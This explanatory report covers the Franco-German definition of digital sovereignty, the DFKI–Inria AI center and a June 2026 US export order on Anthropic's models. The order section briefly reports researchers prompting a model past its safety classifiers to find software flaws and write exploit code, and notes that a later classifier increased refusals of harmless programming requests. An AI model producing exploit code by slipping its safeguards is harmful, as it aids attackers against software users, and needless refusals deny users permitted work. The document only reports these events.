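# The Franco-German AI research center and joint definition of digital sovereignty of June 2026

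## What Germany and France announced in Paris in June 2026

On 17 June 2026 the governments of Germany and France jointly defined digital sovereignty as the ability to develop, use and control digital technology independently and to keep the final decision over one's own processes. They published the definition in a short text, the Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty (the joint paper). The definition fills one paragraph, and lists of criteria take up much of the rest. The next day the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science and technology, signed an agreement to set up a French-German Center on AI.

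The joint paper and the Center are separate initiatives, though both were announced at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, and the people behind both spoke of Europe's digital sovereignty. The digital ministers presented the joint paper and addressed it to the European Commission and the EU's member states. The Center is a project of the two institutes, and the research ministers attended its signing. Neither the joint paper nor DFKI's announcement of the Center mentions the other initiative. Ministers at the fair were also thinking about an American order from the week before, which barred foreign nationals from the newest models of the AI company Anthropic, but both projects were already under way by then.

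VivaTech, a trade fair, drew more than 200,000 attendees over four days, with some 15,000 startups and 60 country pavilions, according to Tech.eu's *VivaTech 2026 marks its 10th anniversary with a record-breaking edition* (2026). Germany was the fair's Country of the Year and sent both its digital minister and its research minister, which probably helps explain why two Franco-German announcements fell within a day of each other. The French media group Les Echos–Le Parisien and the advertising group Publicis organise the fair. Although both announcements were about relying less on foreign technology, the fair's founding partners have since 2026 included AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of the largest American suppliers, according to the list printed by TNGlobal (2026).

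### The joint paper of 17 June

Karsten Wildberger, who heads the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS), presented the paper for Germany. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, presented it for France. She answers to the economy minister, whose title already included sovereignty before the joint paper came out. The record of a parliamentary hearing in May, the Assemblée nationale's *Commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026), lists a minister for the economy, finance and "industrial, energy and digital sovereignty". Roland Lescure, who holds that post, spoke alongside Wildberger at the fair's opening, as Davies reported in *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*.

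Work on the text had begun in November 2025, when the two governments agreed at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty to form a joint task force that would define measurable indicators and produce policy recommendations by 2026, according to CADE's *European leaders advance coordinated push for digital sovereignty at Berlin summit*. BMDS's press release *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) lists members from BMDS, the German Chancellery and the Direction générale des entreprises, the French economy ministry's department for business policy, but none from either country's research ministry.

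The joint paper does not by itself change the law. The governments describe it in the text as political in nature and "legally non-binding". It puts no conditions on what private companies buy and does not oblige any EU member state to invest or spend public money. It also excludes defence and national security, which the EU treaties reserve to the member states. A German ministry that renewed its contract with Microsoft on 18 June did not violate the joint paper, which contains no rules.

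The two governments want the text to influence other people's decisions. They published it two weeks after the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU regulation that would, among other things, grade the cloud services used by public bodies. The European Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate that proposal. Wildberger said he wanted as many member states as possible to back the definition, and wanted to include the subject in coming legislation. Others can use the paper voluntarily, and a company, for example, could use the criteria to check where its own systems are vulnerable.

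Wildberger and Le Hénanff launched a third initiative on the same day, the Franco-German Forum for the Future. It is a platform for meetings between companies, researchers and officials, coordinated by the two digital ministries. Its name is easily confused with the Center's, but the Forum will not do AI research. It is based on Article 22 of the Aachen Treaty, the friendship treaty that the two countries signed in 2019. Its first tasks, as set out in BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026), are to produce a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for buyers of digital products and a method for measuring what digital dependencies cost businesses. The ministries scheduled the Forum's first event on the margins of VivaTech on 18 June, the same day the institutes signed their agreement.

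### The agreement of 18 June

Dorothee Bär, Germany's minister for research, technology and space, and Philippe Baptiste, France's minister for higher education, research and space, attended the signing. The heads of the two institutes, Antonio Krüger of DFKI and Bruno Sportisse of Inria, were also there. The institutes had announced the signing for 10 a.m. on the stage of the German pavilion.

The two partners are quite different kinds of organisation. DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit GmbH, the German form of a private limited company. It is a public-private partnership, with the federal government, several German states, universities and companies represented on its supervisory board. It has about 960 staff and 600 graduate students and specialises in turning research into prototypes and product functions, according to DFKI's *Company Profile*. It gets no basic institutional funding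 from the state and is funded by the projects it wins. Its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists 22 public grants for 2025 totalling roughly €71 million, including about €25.5 million from Bär's ministry and €8.6 million from the European Commission. The same entry records a gift of more than €330,000 from the American chipmaker Intel for basic AI research. Employees of Microsoft's German subsidiary and the chip company NVIDIA sit on the supervisory board alongside people from SAP, BMW and Deutsche Telekom, according to DFKI's *Supervisory Board*.

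Inria is part of the French state. It dates from 1967, and the research and economy ministries supervise it jointly, according to its profile on the networking site b2match, *Inria*. More than 3,800 scientists work in its 220 project teams, according to *Institut national de recherche en sciences et technologies du numérique*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Inria shares most of these teams with universities. According to Hcéres, the French agency that evaluates research bodies, Inria has nine research centres and works in computing, automatic control and applied mathematics, with missions ranging from basic research to advising the government on policy. Inria also publishes open source software and helps its researchers found companies.

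The institutes signed an agreement to build the Center, which had no offices or programs on 18 June, although DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) used "Establish" in its headline and Krüger spoke of the Center's founding. The institutes planned to start setting up offices at their existing sites from July and to launch the first programs in late 2026. On 8 July, Saarland University's *KI-Land Saarland soll Europas Zukunft sichern* (2026) still described the Center as something the two institutes want to build. At the Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026) on 17 July, the two governments cited AI research with DFKI and Inria as an example of closer cooperation. They also committed themselves to extending it to other EU countries, a commitment that is political, like the joint paper.

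### The terms of the debate

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The newest chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic use frontier models, but a small model that filters spam is not one, however useful it is. As newer models surpass older ones, a country that builds a frontier model this year may not have one next year.

Most people use AI models through a *cloud service*, which is computing rented over the internet instead of done on the customer's own machines. A phone that backs up its photos online uses one, and so does a town hall that keeps its building permits on a supplier's servers. A *hyperscaler* is one of the few very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. People often use a hyperscaler without knowing it. A family that books a campsite through a small French website, for example, may well be using Amazon's computers.

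A *critical dependency* is reliance on a foreign supplier whose loss would stop an important activity. On the day of the Berlin summit, Cloudflare, an American company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites, broke down, and sites whose own servers were working became unreachable. At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron used the outage to argue for common European safeguards, heise online reported in *Sovereignty Summit*. The cause was a technical fault, but a shop that sells only online loses the day's orders whether its supplier breaks down or cuts off service because a foreign government orders it to.

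*Lock-in* is a different problem, and it can exist even when the supplier is working well. The customer stays because switching suppliers would take too much time or money. For example, a city office with twenty years of templates and spreadsheets in Microsoft Office is legally free to leave. But it would have to convert the files, rebuild the forms that other programs read, and retrain everybody, so it renews the license. At the same summit, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised "sovereign digital workplaces" for the federal administration within three years. He left open whether that meant giving up Microsoft Office.

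The alternatives that Germany and France offer, openDesk and La Suite Numérique, are *open source*, which means anyone may read, change and run their code. If the company that maintains openDesk for an office went out of business, the office could hire another company to maintain the same code, which it could not do with Microsoft Office. Open source does not end an office's dependence on suppliers entirely, because somebody still has to run the software and fix its faults, and it may run in an Amazon data centre.

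An *extraterritorial law* applies outside a country's borders to its companies or the data they hold. The example that comes up most in Europe is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order demand data from a company under US jurisdiction, wherever the company stores it. If a tax adviser in Lyon keeps clients' files in Microsoft's cloud on servers near Paris, an American order to Microsoft can reach those files even though they never leave France, because Microsoft controls them. If only the adviser holds the encryption key, however, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled data. The CLOUD Act covers who may read data and gives nobody the power to switch off a service, which is a separate worry that needs separate remedies.

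### The dispute

Suppose that a hospital in Bremen stores its patient records with a German company, in a German-owned data centre, and that the company runs software licensed from Microsoft. Microsoft writes the security updates, and if they stopped, the system would slowly become unsafe. Under the definition of 17 June, whether the hospital is independent depends on who has the final decision, but the hospital, the German company and Microsoft each decide something.

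The two governments would accept suppliers from trusted countries outside the EU under certain conditions. Wildberger told the audience in Paris: "Sovereignty is not isolation. It is openness from a position of strength." Others wanted the definition to go further. Stéfane Fermigier (2026), co-president of the CNLL, which represents French open source companies, was glad that it covers private organisations as well as the state, since private companies account for the largest share of digital activity in both countries. He also wrote that the paper settles several points his association had pressed for at least eighteen months but leaves others out completely. Others object, from the opposite side, that a supplier's nationality is a poor guide to its reliability. The disagreement is over whether users are independent only if a European owner controls the technology, or whether they have enough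 control themselves as long as they can leave any supplier they choose.

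## The US order on Anthropic's models and how far it explains the two moves

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new AI model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners to use in defending software against attack, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both versions unless Anthropic obtained a license, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans.

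Germany and France presented their joint paper the following Wednesday, and many people connected the two events. Davies, reporting from VivaTech for Euronews, began with the suspension and presented sovereignty as the two countries' answer to it. The order explains a good deal of what ministers said on stage that week, but much less about the joint paper and the research center that they and the two institutes had come to present.

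### The letter of 12 June

The order stemmed from a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of computing power. They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, so that it identified weaknesses in software and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

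US officials took the weakness far more seriously. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

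Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, then sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (11:21 p.m. in Paris). Lutnick required a license for every export or transfer of either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

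The June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic needed a license before a French engineer could use Fable 5, whether she was in Lyon or in San Francisco on a work visa. Anthropic's own employees on work visas lost access to the model. The order did not treat French citizens with permanent residence in the United States as foreign nationals.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those services would do with them. Anthropic and officials who talked to the press connected the order to Amazon's report.

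The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A billing address, for example, does not show citizenship. Anthropic therefore turned both models off worldwide. Its older models kept running, so a European company using Claude that weekend lost the newest version but not the whole service.

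The evidence on how dangerous the technique was favours Anthropic. When the company tested other models on the same task, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*, the New York Times later reported that some of the officials involved had come to regard the document that prompted the alarm as misleading.

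Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, also offers the best explanation of why an order about a security flaw singled out foreigners. According to press reports, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, but no American law gave officials a quick and clear way to force that. Export controls were available immediately, but they regulate what foreigners receive and do little to restrict what Americans do at home. The United States used them the same way in the 1990s on strong encryption, which Americans could use freely but could not freely export. Christakis concludes that the distinction by nationality came from the legal tool and that Washington was not targeting Europe. He is probably right, though he relies on press accounts of private talks. He also criticizes the tool because it shut out a French team defending a hospital's network but did not stop an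 American criminal from using the model.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department usually controls exports by publishing rules and lists, but its Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company a confidential *is-informed letter*. The letter says that the company now needs a license for something it could previously sell without one. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes how the department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June order used the same kind of letter to restrict exports to the whole world. Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June, the day before the joint paper came out.

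Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

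Neither ground fits the order well. The regulation covers a limited set of countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians. The section on emerging technology requires consultation between agencies and public notice, and on 18 June members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether it had met those requirements (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

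A more basic doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that the government might want to control:

- The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone who has them, and enough computers, can run a copy. Sending them to another country fits the ordinary idea of an export.
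- The model's *outputs* are the texts it produces. Some could count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a tool for cyberattacks.
- *Access* is the ability to send the model questions and get answers.

The June order covered access, which is the hardest of these to call an export. When the engineer in Lyon uses Fable 5, she sends a question over the internet and receives text, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that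 the department did not already have that power.

The government can argue that access to a model can gradually give away part of what its weights contain, because a foreign company can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with how export rules treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Showing controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but showing object code does not, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers an export. The analogy is good, though a court might give more weight to national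 security than to consistency with the software rules.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Anthropic's Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, arguing that the order went beyond what the statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

### How access returned

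The government loosened the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, noting "significant progress", and dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The listed organisations were American and run and defend critical infrastructure. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. Fable 5 still required a license. For the next few days, a French citizen working at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, but a hospital in France could use neither model.

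On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 became available again to customers worldwide, less than three weeks after it had gone. According to Spencer Fane's summary, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity.

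Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and redirects blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during routine programming. The company also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that advance AI capabilities in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models before a broad release.

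These terms do not distinguish foreign customers from American ones, and both groups regained access to Fable 5 at the same time. As of 30 June, however, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations and was still talking to the government about its international partners. An update the next day announced that access to both models was back but did not mention those partners, so it does not show when a European bank or power company could use Mythos 5 again.

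By then Washington had also asked OpenAI to initially release its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed, so the government got a restricted release without an export order.

### What was already under way

When Wildberger spoke in Paris on 17 June, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been suspended for more than four days and nobody knew when they would return. He said the suspension had shown everyone that "rules can change overnight, and sovereignty means we can still act". Wildberger was the minister who presented the joint paper, so his remark gives some support to the view that it was a response to Washington.

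The mood in Europe also supports that reading. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella on the far right and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left both treated it as proof that France depends too much on American technology, and a European Commission spokesperson called it a further illustration of the need for technological sovereignty. On the morning the fair opened, the news agency AFP reported in *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (Digital Journal, 2026) that Washington had pushed dependence on foreign technology to the top of the agenda, so a digital minister who ignored the subject that day would have seemed out of touch.

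But the process that produced the joint paper began the summer before. At their joint council of ministers on 29 August 2025, the two governments announced a summit on digital sovereignty, according to the German Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*. They held it in Berlin on 18 November, with ministers from 23 EU member states and more than 900 participants. There they set up the task force that wrote the paper. Its job included defining what counts as a European digital service and shaping policy for sectors such as cloud services and AI, as Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence* reported at the time. In early December, France and Germany informed the other member states about the task force in a Council of the European Union note, *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025).

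The main disagreement the task force had to settle was also visible in Berlin in November 2025. Macron wanted buyers to choose a European product wherever one existed, and Lescure called for European preference in public purchasing, according to Heise's *European Digital Summit*. Wildberger said digital sovereignty was essentially about having a real choice. Merz wanted Europe to take its own path to sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude any supplier that followed the rules, heise online reported. The joint paper puts suppliers with a European parent company first and admits those from trusted partner states under conditions. This looks like a settlement of the November argument, which can be explained without the events of June 2026.

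The most telling evidence is a short news item, *France, Germany set to unveil joint 'European digital service' criteria* (Newman, 2026), published at 16:23 GMT on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5 and three days before Lutnick's letter. Newman reported that the two countries would present a joint definition at VivaTech the following week. The French government hoped it would help shape future EU rules. The place, week and purpose were therefore set before the US order was issued.

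Newman wrote of a definition of a "European digital service", but the published paper defines digital sovereignty. The governments are unlikely to have widened the subject after 12 June, since the December note already described the task force as one on "European Digital Sovereignty". They also had hardly any time, because Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic late on a Friday night, European time, which left a weekend and two working days before publication. Any change of substance would have needed agreement between two German offices and a French one.

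The governments' accounts agree with these dates. In the German press release of 17 June, Le Hénanff traced the common understanding to an intensive dialogue since the Berlin summit, and neither the release nor the joint paper mentions the American order. A month later, the Franco-German Ministerial Council again described the joint position as building on Berlin and VivaTech. Ministers want to appear far-sighted, so their later statements are weak evidence on their own. The December note and Newman's report are much stronger evidence because they were written before Lutnick acted.

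The evidence from before June is thinner for the Center. DFKI and Inria had been formal partners since 2020. In BMFTR and MESR's *Future Cooperation in AI Research, Development, and Infrastructures* (2025), a roadmap from September of that year, the two research ministries named both institutes among the key actors in Franco-German AI research and promised a process for choosing joint strategic projects, but did not mention a joint center. Artefact's *Inria x DFKI* (2025) lists a fifteen-minute talk on the institutes' cooperation, "Creating a bi-national AI Research Powerhouse", on 25 November, a week after the Berlin summit. The talk's title suggests that the institutes already had something larger in mind than more shared projects, although its description does not mention an agreement or offices.

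A hurried response to the order is implausible because a German company and a French state institute would have had to negotiate the agreement, plan offices and programs, and get two ministers to the signing, all within six days. The Center's purpose is also a poor fit for such a response. Its core is a "Project Factory" meant to turn joint research into prototypes and software for industry, health and transport. An institute alarmed by the loss of Fable 5 would more likely have announced a plan to train a competing model.

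The order therefore gave both announcements urgency, and it gave Wildberger an example that everyone at the fair already knew. Earlier drafts of the joint paper could show whether the order did more than that. Two passages in the published text could be late additions. One calls for protection against "external coercion", including through "technological restrictions", and the other for Europeans to keep access to state-of-the-art digital solutions. Both fit the events of 12 June rather well, but they also fit older worries about chips and American cloud services. If a draft from early June lacked them, the order probably changed the paper. For the Center, the evidence would be letters showing that the institutes brought the signing forward, or money that a ministry added after 12 June.

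The order could also have affected the European Frontier AI initiative later on. The order took away a frontier model, and in July the two governments promised to set up the bodies behind the initiative "in the very short term", with a third member state expected to join before the end of the summer. They did not connect that timetable to the order, and frontier AI had already been one of the themes in Berlin, so the speed alone does not prove that the order had an effect. Records showing that the governments changed the schedule or the budget because of the suspension would be much better evidence.

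## What the joint paper says: the definition, its six dimensions and how they apply

The joint paper is six pages long in English and names no company and no country outside the EU. It gives the reasons for acting, defines digital sovereignty, briefly explains how to apply the definition, and then lists criteria under six headings, which the governments call dimensions. BMDS put the English text on its website. The PDF, France and Germany's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), adds a French text that differs in several places and can help clarify the English where it is vague. Neither text has legal force.

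### The definition, phrase by phrase

The governments define digital sovereignty as the "capability and capacity" to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technology, including hardware, in an independent, self-determined and secure way. The purpose is to strengthen the holder's ability to act independently and to give it "final decision-making authority" over its own processes.

The governments do not explain the difference between "capability" and "capacity", but in ordinary English capability means knowing how to do something, and capacity means having enough people and equipment to do it. A tax office with two excellent programmers may have the capability to run its own software but lack the capacity to run it for a whole country. The French definition has only one word, *capacité*, but the next paragraph of the French text has "la capacité et les moyens" (the ability and the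 means) for the same English pair, which supports this reading.

The five verbs range from making a technology to controlling it in daily use, and the governments do not specify whether a holder needs all five abilities. A small town hall will never develop a processor, so the sensible reading is that Europe as a whole needs all five and everybody else needs the ones their work depends on. Including hardware sets a very high bar even for Europe. The European Commission grades cloud services on its own sovereignty test, and its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, written after the test was first used in a tender, concludes that the top grade is not relevant today because Europe depends on others for chips and other hardware.

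The definition concerns the final decision over the holder's own processes, and the holder does not need to own the technology. The hospital in Bremen, whose German supplier runs software licensed from Microsoft, decides how it keeps its records and whether to change supplier. But Microsoft decides when to stop issuing updates, which could force the hospital to change how it works. The definition leaves open whether the hospital has the final decision because it can leave, or lacks it because Microsoft can force it to change. The governments do speak of "strengthening" an ability, which suggests that a hospital can be more or less sovereign.

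Under the definition, the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation can hold digital sovereignty. Their interests can conflict, and the governments do not rank the four holders. For example, a German carmaker that picks an American cloud because it is cheaper is using its own authority to decide, but it is also adding to Germany's dependence. CIGREF, which represents large French companies as users of digital technology, treats digital sovereignty as a power that only the state can hold. According to Fermigier (2026), in *Sur le Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty*, CIGREF told his association that CIGREF's members consider the joint paper's ideas irrelevant to them. He speaks for companies that would like to sell to those members, so he has a reason to be annoyed, but he quotes CIGREF's position word for word.

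The list does not include individuals. The earlier *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* does, referring to the ability of "individuals, businesses and institutions" to act independently. Austria initiated that declaration, and all EU member states adopted it shortly before the Berlin summit of November 2025 (Council of the European Union, 2025). The joint paper mentions citizens mainly as people who should learn more about digital technology.

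The declaration also defined sovereignty more loosely, as the ability to act autonomously and "to freely choose their own solutions". A country could meet that definition by choosing freely among three American suppliers. The joint paper adds the ability to develop and control the technology. A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, had criticised the declaration for overlooking the legal meaning of sovereignty, which is the ultimate authority to impose and enforce law. The joint paper partly meets that criticism, because the first of its six dimensions is about enforcing rules. However, its "final decision-making authority" is not authority in the legal sense, since a bakery can have it over its ordering system.

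The governments balance the definition with conditions on competitiveness and openness. Sovereignty should be oriented towards technologically and economically competitive solutions, and requirements should rely on comparisons with the rest of the world. European companies and governments should also keep access to state-of-the-art products from anywhere. A month later, the Franco-German Ministerial Council restated the common understanding as strengthening Europe's capacity to act independently while preserving open markets, innovation, competitiveness and cooperation with trusted partners. This version left out the final decision and added open markets. The omission may mean little, since the two governments were summing up for a wide audience, but the restatement appears in a passage about joining forces for the coming EU negotiations.

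### Enforcement and skills

The governments call the first two dimensions foundational. The first covers the ability to implement and enforce one's own conditions. The risk is that a European rule or contract can't be enforced in practice because the supplier answers to somebody else.

The most concrete criterion in the text favours a supplier whose *top holding company*, the company at the head of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in an EU member state. A supplier from a "trusted international partner state" can also qualify "under certain risk-based conditions". An American company therefore does not count as European just because it has a subsidiary in Frankfurt. But the criterion sets no limit on foreign shareholders, so a company run from Paris meets it even if American funds own most of its shares. A separate criterion calls for suppliers to disclose who owns what percentage,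 including along the chain of subcontractors.

The text does not list trusted partner states, and nobody has the task of deciding which countries qualify. Partners should respect human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law, and meet basic data protection standards. They should also meet Europe's own requirements for digital sovereignty, which is nearly circular, since the text is trying to set out those requirements. Le Monde Informatique's *Le couple franco-allemand s'accorde sur la souveraineté numérique* describes the openness to partners as an important concession to the German approach. It also mentions an agreement between Germany and AWS to build a €7.8 billion cloud in Germany, isolated from the rest of Amazon's infrastructure. Amazon's head office is in the United States, so that cloud would meet the criterion only if the United States counted as a trusted partner and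 the cloud satisfied the unstated conditions. The German internet industry association, eco (2026), welcomed the joint paper but opposes any blanket rule on country of origin.

Under the same dimension, suppliers should disclose their economic, legal and technical dependencies on countries outside the EU, but may keep trade secrets. The Bremen hospital's supplier is German and meets the criterion on the top holding company, but its product relies on Microsoft software. Checking the head office would not reveal this dependence, which is the weakest point in the arrangement. A buyer learns of it only if the supplier discloses it.

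Two other criteria concern foreign authorities and standards. The governments want legal and technical limits on extraterritorial access to data, but only where such access is "critical to sovereignty", a phrase they do not define. They also want international standards, "open source standards in particular", so that buyers can replace one technology with another. The French text has *standards ouverts* (open standards), which makes more sense. An open standard is a published specification that any program can follow, open source or not. Many closed-source programs can write PDF files, for example.

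The second dimension covers the ability to design, deploy and use technology. The risk is that Europe has nobody who can build a system, judge one before buying it or keep it running. Most of the criteria are national policy aims, such as strong research in AI, microelectronics and quantum technology, better access to venture capital, and enough European experts on the committees that write technical standards. A few concern the workplace. Organisations should have people who know how to buy and operate digital systems and analyse their dependencies. Workers' representatives should take part when an employer introduces new technology. Users should be able to help develop what they use, especially through open source.

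### Value created in Europe

The third dimension is about economic value. The governments want demand for sovereign products, partly from public purchasing, to support investment and skilled jobs in the EU, which would lead to better European products. If this doesn't happen, Europe keeps paying for technology that others develop, and its own companies stay small. The governments note that most of Europe's digital companies have fewer than 250 employees and have trouble growing.

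The criteria here are called indicators and "aim to measure the share of value added generated within the EU". The paper gives no formula for this, but it does give examples that a buyer could use: whether a service relies mainly on European technology suppliers, whether core development and critical support take place in the EU, and where its employees and operational control are located. An American company with a thousand engineers in Munich could do well on some of these, while a French start-up that resells American software could do badly despite its European head office.

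The area covered also differs slightly from that of the first dimension. One indicator counts economic value created in the EU or the European Economic Area, which adds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, but the rule on the top holding company mentions only EU member states. A cloud company in Oslo therefore creates value that counts as European, but because its head office is outside the EU, it would need Norway to count as a trusted partner. This mismatch may be an oversight, since Norway would presumably pass any test of trust, but a purchasing office that copied the wording into a tender would have to deal with it.

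### Data, switching and infrastructure

The governments group the last three dimensions under technical and systemic capabilities. The fourth, data protection, is the shortest of the six, with only one paragraph and no list of criteria. The governments see a risk from cyberattacks and from foreign laws that apply to data held in Europe. They call on the European Commission to define the highest standards of protection for the most sensitive data and to make privacy-enhancing technologies compulsory. These technologies, such as encryption, minimize how much data is exposed when people store or use it. The governments do not specify which data is the most sensitive. Patient records seem an obvious candidate, but the Bremen hospital could not use this dimension to judge its supplier until the Commission had written the standards.

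The fifth dimension, substitutability and interoperability, deals with lock-in. *Interoperability* means that systems from different makers can work together and exchange data. Buyers should be able to change provider "within reasonable time and financial expenditure", but the paper gives no figure for either. In the French version, systems must (*doivent*) be designed to make this possible, while the English version only describes systems that are designed this way.

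This dimension has the most practical list. Systems should be modular, so that an office can replace its video call software without replacing its email, and should use open data formats and interfaces. Buyers should work out in advance how they would leave a supplier, technically, financially and legally, and should plan to use several suppliers. Each program should come with a *software bill of materials*, a complete list of the pieces of code inside it, including those its maker took from elsewhere. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used piece of code, the hospital can then check within minutes whether its system contains it. The governments say open source "can and should play an important role" here, but they do not require it.

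Fermigier particularly welcomed this dimension, because assessments that concentrate on foreign law often omit the cost of leaving. He had proposed a framework with five dimensions in September 2025: jurisdictional, operational, technical, economic and data. In his view, the governments adopted nearly the same structure and made substitutability a sixth dimension. The overlap is clear for jurisdiction, economics and data, but less so for skills and research. Gaia-X, a European association that develops common rules for sharing data and cloud services, also stresses portability and the ability to use several suppliers, and considers sovereignty more than a matter of ownership. It offers its own framework as a way of putting the joint paper into practice, so it has an interest in supporting the paper.

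Infrastructure resilience, the sixth dimension, addresses the risk that the machines, networks or energy that everything else depends on fail or become unavailable. The governments want critical IT infrastructure to be under "domestic control" and to rely in future "primarily" on solutions from EU member states. The French version uses *contrôle national* (national control), so a French-managed data centre in Poland might not count as domestic for Poland. It also uses *basées dans l'UE* (based in the EU) to describe the solutions, which could include an American company's data centre in Ireland. The English wording better supports excluding that data centre.

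The list under this heading is the broadest. It includes computing centres for AI, quantum computing and cloud services, as well as competitive energy prices, diversified supplies of components, fast networks and access to satellites. It also includes sustainable energy and longer use of hardware.

### What a buyer can check

The governments want to protect Europe from outside pressure and keep its sensitive data safe, but also to build up European research, companies and skills. As a result, the paper lists criteria that a purchasing officer could check quickly alongside goals that would take Europe decades to reach. It does not separate the two kinds, but most are fairly easy to sort.

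| Dimension | Can be checked for one service | Describes a country or the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Head office of the top holding company, ownership shares, disclosed dependencies, barriers to foreign access | Means of prosecuting cybercriminals, international standards |
| Skills and research | Buyer's ability to run the service, users' ability to help develop it | Research base, venture capital, experts on standards committees |
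| Value creation | Location of development, support and operational control, share of European suppliers | Competition among innovative companies, citizens' digital skills |
| Data protection | Nothing specific until the Commission sets standards | Common protection for the most sensitive data |
| Substitutability | Open formats, software bill of materials, exit plan, second supplier | Shared European requirements for interfaces |
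| Infrastructure | Level of security, sources of components | Data centres, energy prices, networks, satellites |

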